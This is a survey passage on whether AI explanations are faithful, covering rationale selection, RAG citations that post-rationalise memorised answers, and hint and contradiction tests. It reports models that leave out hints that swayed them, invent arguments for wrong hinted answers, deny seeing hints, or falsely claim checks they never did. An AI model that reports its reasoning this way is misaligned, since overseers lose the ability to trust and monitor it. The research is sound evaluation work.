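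Lei and colleagues used a looser measure, counting a selected word as correct if it came from a sentence that annotators had linked to the right aspect of the beer.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Words with the highest attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |

By this measure, the suspicious colour words would also be correct, since they come from sentences about appearance, and the word "the" from such a sentence would be correct too.

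Low agreement with human annotations can still be a useful warning. When *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gave its selector the predicted label and let it keep 10% of each full review, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but precision against the annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. Adding the adversary brought precision back to 85.7%, with an accuracy of 86.2%. The fall in precision fits the other evidence that this selector was encoding labels.

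High agreement with annotators is weaker evidence that a rationale is faithful, because annotators mark the words that would justify the label to a person, without seeing the model. A match therefore shows that the rationale is plausible. If a film-review model relies on ratings such as "7 / 10", a faithful rationale would include the rating and score badly against annotators who had marked the adjectives. A selector could also keep only words that people find plausible but use its choice among them to signal the label.

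### Citations in answers from language models

Large language models now select evidence mostly by citing it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer with markers such as [2] after its statements. A selector hides the rest of the input from the model that makes the prediction, but a model that cites passages has read all of them and may also have learned the answer in training. Even if a system showed the model only the passages it would cite, the model could still answer from memory.

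Quotations have the same limitation. A reader can check that a quoted sentence appears word for word in the source, but the model may have produced the answer first and then found a sentence to match it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards.

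#### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG. They took short statements from the model's answers, appended them to other passages and asked the same questions again. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had classed it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

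Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control in which they planted nothing. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already cited a passage for another sentence, it cited that passage somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases with planted words and in 100% of cases without them. A high raw citation rate for these passages can therefore reflect how the researchers chose them rather than the planted words.

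The table shows how often planting four words made a model cite a previously uncited passage for the same claim. The control rate for these passages is zero, because without the planted words the model receives the original prompt and gives the original answer. The last three columns show search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

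| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding correct answers did not make citations more faithful, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. The control can't explain why these rates are so much lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57%. The two studies used different models and planted different text, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whether or not the original wording reappeared.

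Planting words in a passage also changes what the passage says. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited the summary instead. The model may have matched words superficially, but the planted words may also have influenced its answer, in which case the new citation was partly faithful. The experiment is better evidence that a few matching words can redirect a citation than that the answer came from memory.

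#### Editing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original number must have another source for it. For example, when they changed the date of the Seljuk Empire's founding to 1866 in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages.

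| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. An earlier version of the experiment gave a rate of 18.7% for Qwen2.5-7B because the researchers had left the original year in the passages' titles, where the model could read it.

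The rates also depend on how far the false year is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so Abbas and colleagues say that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. The original answer might have drawn on both memory and the passage. The lowest rates are therefore the best guide to ordinary use. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but said it looked wrong, which the study counted as using the passage.

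#### Why ordinary checks miss the problem

Developers usually check citations with an entailment model, which predicts whether a passage supports a statement. Abbas and colleagues found that four such models did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, since a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, but not this experiment, where the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. An accurate entailment model should have detected the wrong numbers, so the result also shows that these checkers are weak.

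Removing passages and measuring the effect on the answer's likelihood did only slightly better, because other passages or memory can make up for the missing one. The best signal compared the model's output probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. It ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages 79% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. However, it mainly detects what the model could have answered without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number from memory for 220 claims, but followed the edited passage for 191 of them. More than half of the citations this signal flagged would have been sound, whichever model and cut-off the researchers chose.

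van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the source of the problem. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, and copied internal states between the two runs. Copying the state at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer itself had less influence. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

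The comparison is biased toward that conclusion because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would better test whether the model cites a document just because it names the country. The experiments also cover only one model and very short documents.

None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so the rates they report may not hold for those models. However, a developer can run the editing test without access to a model's internals, on any RAG system that allows changes to the retrieved passages. The false value should be plausible, and it has to replace the original everywhere the model could read it, including in titles.

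## Models that write an explanation with their answer

A free-text rationale can include facts and reasoning that aren't in the input, unlike a selected phrase or a cited passage. Researchers first used explanations written by people to train models to write such rationales.

### Learning from human explanations

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, a dataset of roughly 570,000 sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, the pair "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck" is labelled entailment, and the annotator explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Annotators saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote a sentence using at least half of those words.

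In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a dataset of explanations written by annotators for multiple-choice questions. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." These annotators also knew the right answer before they wrote their explanations.

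Camburu and colleagues tested whether models could write correct explanations using only accidental clues in the data. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in second sentences that contradict the first. Models given only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but wrote only about 7 correct explanations. A correct explanation is therefore good evidence that the part of the network that wrote it used both sentences, but the part that chose the label could still have relied on such clues.

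They then compared models that choose the label first with models that write the explanation first, grading the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. For the label-first model, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly.

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 49.8% |
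| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The order may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers tuned the first kind of model for label accuracy and the second for explanation quality. An explanation counted as "correct" if it was a valid argument for the label, which doesn't make it faithful.

Rajani and colleagues trained one model to write an explanation of each question and another to choose an answer after reading the question and explanation. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. With human explanations it reached 89.8%, but 58% of those explanations contained the answer, so an explanation can help a model simply by stating the answer.

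### What each order permits

Large language models can produce explanations without a special dataset. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) describes putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with an explanation either before or after each answer. A model trained to follow instructions can also explain its answers without examples, so a developer can ask for the answer and explanation in either order.

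Write x for the input, y for the answer and z for the explanation. A model that answers first generates them with probability

p(y | x) × p(z | x, y)

When a model writes its answer first, the explanation that follows can't influence the answer. At best, the explanation describes how the model reached the answer, but the model may instead have reconstructed a likely reason from the question and the answer. Readers can't tell which it did from the text alone.

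A model that explains first generates

p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, as in chain-of-thought prompting, the explanation can influence the answer. It doesn't have to, because the model still has access to the input and may get the answer directly from it.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) distinguishes chain-of-thought from a stricter design that predicts the answer y from the explanation z alone, p(y | z). Camburu and colleagues' explanation-first models use the stricter design, so the input can affect the label only through the explanation. But the explanation can still reveal a label that the model computed before writing it. In e-SNLI, a network given only the human-written explanations predicted the correct label 96.8% of the time. A model could therefore use the word "sleeping" in the input to predict contradiction, then write an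 explanation that gives a different reason but still indicates contradiction.

The stricter design also fails when the explanation leaves out something the answer depends on. For example, "A woman is a person" can explain both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) found that this design worked well on e-SNLI but not on the more complex questions of CoS-E.

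A third approach trains one model to produce both the answer and the explanation. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) describes versions based on T5, a model that treats every language task as turning one text into another. Sun notes that using one model for both can make answers and explanations more consistent. But a model that writes both as text still has to write one before the other, so it has the limits of whichever order it uses. Sharing parameters also doesn't guarantee that the two outputs depend on the same computation, and an explanation can be consistent with an answer without describing what caused it.

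The evidence a model selects may depend little on whether it writes its explanation first or last. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared the excerpts that models selected as evidence when they wrote in each order. Of all the excerpts selected across the two orders, an average of 87% were selected in both. This overlap doesn't show whether the evidence was faithful.

Whether a model explains before or after it answers can affect its accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model classified film reviews with 92% accuracy without explanations, 88% when it answered first and 85% when it explained first. The model explained its answers by scoring each word, which may be a poor way to reason about the sentiment of a whole review.

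### Why imitating people rewards plausibility

A model that learns from human explanations usually minimises

loss = −Σ_t log p(e_t | x, y, e_1, …, e_(t−1))

where e_t is token t of the human explanation. The loss falls as the human's words become more likely, and nothing in it measures how the model chose y.

For example, one SNLI pair has a sentence about a fisherman using a cellphone on a boat and another about a fisherman sleeping on his boat. An annotator might explain the contradiction by writing that someone using a phone is awake. One model might predict the contradiction by comparing the two sentences, while another might predict it from the word "sleeping" alone. Both would be trained on the same explanation, so training would reward the second model for a false account of its own prediction.

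Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, also note that people and models may solve a task in different ways. Human explanations may not describe how people would solve it either, since the annotators for both datasets started from the correct answer. Prompting doesn't remove the problem, because large language models also learn from text in which people explain things. This may be why Claude described the school method of addition after using a different one.

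### Training on what changed the answer

To reward faithfulness, the training signal has to depend on the model's own behaviour. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built explanations around a word that had influenced the prediction. They found this word with leave-one-out, using a mask in place of the missing word. For the text "I hate waking up early", they could then write an explanation in three styles:

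| Style | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Attribution | hate |
| Redaction | I REDACTED waking up early. |
| Counterfactual | I love waking up early. |

They trained two Tulu-2 models, which are versions of Llama 2, on these explanations. To test an explanation, they edited the input as the explanation described and counted it as faithful if the model's label changed. The table shows what share of the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations were faithful before and after training.

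| Style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| Redaction | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Counterfactual | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Gains carried over between explanation styles. On tweets, for example, a model trained only to name the most important word also got better at redacting words and writing counterfactuals. Gains carried over less well to new tasks, and did so consistently only for attribution. Attribution training on tweets raised the score by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news.

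The test partly explains the low scores, because removing one word often can't change a label that other words also support. On tweets, even the attribution and redaction explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for training passed only 30% of the time. The test also closely resembles the procedure that produced the training data, so the models might have learned which words usually change a label without learning anything about their own computation. Doi and colleagues point out that one trained model named words such as "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" for news. This rules out a fixed list of words, but the model could still have learned in general which words matter.

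#### Rewarding disclosure

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to free-text explanations written after the answer. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and inserting "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model couldn't do well by never mentioning any.

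The main score is the correlation between whether a model mentions an insertion and whether the insertion changed its answer. If a model mentioned 80% of the insertions that changed its answer and 20% of the others, the score on this balanced data would be 0.6. Scores started near zero and, after training, reached 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B on inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 on biased hints. The models also did well on some tasks they hadn't trained on, scoring up to 0.69.

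Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, scoring about 0.54 and 0.55 on inserted words, but they usually still didn't mention the influence when they explained an answer, so detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills. The comparison is less clear for biased hints because the paper reports identical scores for the two kinds of training, which may be a copying error.

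Training on one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other. Llama trained on inserted words scored 0.18 on biased hints, but training it on hints didn't help with words. Qwen showed no such transfer in either direction. The researchers used the models' answers from before training to decide which insertions were influential, and they warn that some of the gain may come from answers shifting to match those old labels. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the final evaluation used the old answers or new ones.

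A model can learn to explain its current behaviour even when its training labels describe its earlier behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a hint or other cue were removed. They took the labels from the model before training and penalised changes in its ordinary answers. Some answers changed anyway, and where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure how much their models' answers had shifted, so it's unclear whether their training had the same benefit.

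Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on reasoning written before the answer, rewarding reasoning that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Some changes removed a cue, such as the claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the reasoning left out the cue's influence, the model rewrote it to include that influence and trained on the new version. Prediction improved by 35 points for changes involving cues, but by only 2 points for more general changes. The improvement didn't extend to cues against an answer. This suggests the models learned to disclose a familiar kind of influence more than to describe their reasoning in general.

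#### Self-knowledge or good guesses

A model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without drawing on access to its own computation. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to improve such predictions in three families of open models. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did. Models may make these predictions well by knowing how language models usually behave. The evidence is mixed, however, because Qwen and GPT-OSS had an advantage in predicting themselves.

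Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence of a link between behaviour and explanation. When they copied internal states between runs, the states that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on changed answers. But each of their models learned about only one kind of cue, whereas Zeng and colleagues tested many kinds of question, so the link may not extend to explanations in general.

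### Turning saliency scores into sentences

A developer can also compute saliency scores and put the highest-scoring parts of the input into a sentence, instead of asking the model for its reasons. The sentence is easy to read, but it is only as faithful as the scores. For the review with both "fantastic" and "superb", a sentence based on leave-one-out scores would wrongly state that neither word mattered.

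*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares such sentences with self-explanations. It uses 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. This measures simulatability, which Mayne and colleagues also use to judge faithfulness. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions. The saliency scores come from MExGen, which changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the generated answer.

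| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and tokens, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
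| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Whole sentences chosen by saliency scores helped much more in predicting models' answers than the explanations models wrote after answering. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of its value came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for its own. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention the institution in the second question, which made it almost obvious that the model would decline to answer. The large gains are therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

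Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the saliency evidence in more fluent prose removed most of the benefit, even though the model was told to add nothing. A developer who wants to present saliency scores in words may do better to quote the highest-scoring sentence in full than to have a language model paraphrase it.

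## Testing whether a written explanation is faithful

Researchers usually test a written explanation by changing the question and comparing the model's answers with its explanations. The simplest tests check whether an explanation mentions a single word that changed the answer, and more demanding ones check whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to other questions.

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

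In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. In one sentence pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair neutral and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model labelled the pair a contradiction and explained, "A man is not a tall person". They counted this explanation as unfaithful because it didn't mention the colour.

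To find such words, they trained a second model to propose insertions that would fit a different label, with four candidates at each of four positions in the text. They also tried inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The tested models were versions of T5-base, which is far smaller than current language models. The table shows the version with the highest rate on each dataset.

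| Dataset | Inputs whose answer changed | Of these, explanations without the inserted word | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Sentences that violate common sense (ComVE) | 62% | 84% | 52% |

An input counts towards the last column if any of its candidates exposed an unfaithful explanation, so trying more candidates could raise the rate. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against treating these figures as estimates of how often the models' explanations are unfaithful overall.

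The inserted word may also have changed the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. An explanation that names that part could then be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues think such cases are rare and that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because adding it changed the answer.

The test also doesn't penalise irrelevant detail, so an explanation that repeated the whole input would always pass. The score that Cheah and colleagues used in training avoids this by also counting mentions of insertions that made no difference.

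Researchers have since applied the test to large language models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a version in which GPT writes 20 insertions for each input, to keep the edited text coherent. Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions often have nothing to do with the question or produce text unlike the model's usual input.

Atanasova and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a new input from the explanation. One model labelled a pair of sentences neutral, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", which the model labelled entailment. The original second sentence also said that the people were about to enter their workplace. That detail may have been the real reason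 for the neutral label, but the explanation left it out.

This test found unfaithful explanations for up to 10% of the e-SNLI pairs, although the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of them. On ComVE, where they could build new inputs for every example, the rate was up to 40%. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that the rules for building these inputs are specific to the two datasets and don't work for others, such as CoS-E.

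### Planting a hint

The effect of a hint on an answer is easier to predict than the effect of an inserted adjective. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts to suggest a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted significantly towards the suggested answer, but their reasoning didn't mention the hint.

In April 2025 Anthropic published a similar test of two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and others put it in made-up metadata. Among cases in which the model had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

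The chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models with rewards for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their chains of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often gave a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.

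Anthropic acknowledges that the situations were contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. If a model could solve a task only by writing out the steps, its written reasoning might be more likely to reveal what it used.

#### How researchers count the cases

The percentages depend on which answers researchers include. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful procedure, which starts with questions that the model answers correctly and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score is

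share acknowledged = (answers that switch to the hint and acknowledge it) / (answers that switch to the hint)

If a hint changes 100 of 1,000 answers and the model's explanations mention its influence in 25 of those cases, the score is 25%, although the explanations omit the hint's influence for only 7.5% of all answers.

Some answers may also switch by chance. If 20 of the 100 would have changed without the hint, those explanations had no influence to acknowledge, and a fairer score is 25 / 80 = 31%. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions because a model would rarely guess the same wrong answer by chance.

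Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models do, even after accounting for false positives.

#### Incomplete or unfaithful

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also mentions reasoning models that used a hint and then denied seeing it. Such a denial is false, but if an explanation only omits the hint, what it does state may still be accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that every short explanation leaves something out, so many explanations that fail hint tests are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

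They first repeated the usual test on three small models, using three types of hint and three sets of questions. In every combination, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then took the failed explanations and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the reasoning had influenced the answer.

They also combined questions with reasoning from different runs. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

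indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

direct effect = p(question with the hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

For example, suppose p is 0.10 for the original question and reasoning. If p rises to 0.45 with the reasoning from the hinted run, the indirect effect is 0.35. If p instead rises to 0.30 when only the hint is added to the question, the direct effect is 0.20. With the hint about a professor, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

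These experiments show that written reasoning can affect an answer, but not that it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. An invented argument for the hinted answer would also make that answer more likely, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the professor's opinion had changed the model's answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence comes from sampling many explanations for each question. They estimate the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

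faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If one of four samples mentions the hint, a random pair of those samples has a 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 chance of including it. With the professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for the other two models. The score hardly rose for hints in metadata or for black squares that marked the suggested answer.

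They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint in every run but mentioned it only in some. But if each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16 would be 0.89 whether or not the reasoning involved it. The flat results for the other hints could mean that the models almost never mention them. Also, at a 13% mention rate, someone who reads a single explanation usually won't see the hint mentioned.

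The language model that judged whether explanations mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but mentions were so rare that a judge could reach that figure by answering "no" almost every time. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. This is a particular problem for faithful@k, which counts a success if even one of 16 samples is falsely reported as a mention. When the researchers kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, their other findings about whether the reasoning mattered did not change.

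Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness. This narrower question may be the important one for someone who monitors a model for improper influences, such as unauthorised access.

#### Models that no longer follow hints

Hint tests also become harder to run as models improve. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal, because a model that ignores hints leaves nothing to measure. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had this problem with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to exam questions that they had to include hints pointing to correct answers as well as wrong ones.

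### Finding contradictions on ordinary questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints by separately asking pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" One answer should be yes and the other no. If a model usually gives the same answer to both, the explanations for at least one question argue for a wrong answer, and a bias toward "yes" or "no" may be shaping the model's arguments.

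For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, and its explanation was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, with the explanation that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

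Their dataset has 4,834 such pairs, on subjects such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. They collected ten responses to each question from 15 models and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that kind leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
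3. The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that preference.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents just two pairs. It may be low partly because that version of Claude had a limit of 1,024 tokens for thinking and often declined to answer. At least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer on 27% of the questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5% and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly, because the model sometimes made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

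A contradiction could arise even when the reasoning is faithful, if changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls and its reasoning then follows from those facts. Models often did cite different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But for the typical model, in 18% of the unfaithful pairs the argument changed without such a change in the facts, as in the river example. The researchers also found signs of the preference for yes or no in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. This supports their explanation, though they acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation.

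Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. Filtering them more strictly lowered the models' rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of the final dataset is still ambiguous, which is far too little to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate but could account for every unfaithful pair from the most consistent models.

They also looked for contradictions within single solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then stated that "careful examination" had ruled out solutions for every n of 2 or more, although its solution contained no such examination. The final answer was correct, so checking only the answer would have missed the false claim. For each of the three developers tested, such shortcuts were less common in the thinking model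 than in the non-thinking one.

### Why the two tests give such different rates

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention a hint in 75% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. In the contradiction test, only 0.04% of its question pairs were unfaithful when it used thinking. These figures are compatible because the contradiction test counts every question pair, and for most pairs little would push the model towards "yes" or "no".

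Suppose a preference for "yes" decides the answers to 5 of 10,000 pairs, and the model mentions this preference in one of the five. It fails to mention the influence in 80% of the affected pairs, but in only 0.04% of all pairs.

The tests also count different failures. A single explanation fails the hint test if it leaves out the hint, whereas a pair of questions fails the contradiction test only if it shows a large and repeated difference in accuracy. The contradiction test would also miss an unmentioned preference if the model still answered both questions correctly. A low failure rate on that test therefore shows that the model rarely contradicts itself on such questions, but is weak evidence of whether it would disclose an influence that did change its answer.

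### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint and contradiction tests look for failures, so they measure little in a model that isn't swayed by hints and answers consistently. Mayne and colleagues instead measure how much an explanation helps predict the model's answers. For example, a model might diagnose a patient with heart disease and explain that the patient's age was decisive. A second model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar but younger patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

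Let A_without and A_with be the shares of correct guesses in the two conditions. The normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, because the number of errors falls by a third. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 is also ten percentage points, but the gain is two thirds. A gain of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative gain means the explanations lowered accuracy.

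Without this adjustment, the gain can look small just because the predictor was already accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) raises this problem in a similar study that included human predictors. But the adjusted figure becomes unstable when few errors are left to correct.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, both questions in a pair came from real records, which differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the odd or impossible combinations of features that random edits can produce. Five language models, including some of the 18, served as predictors.

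Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. It also varied widely by subject, from an average of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

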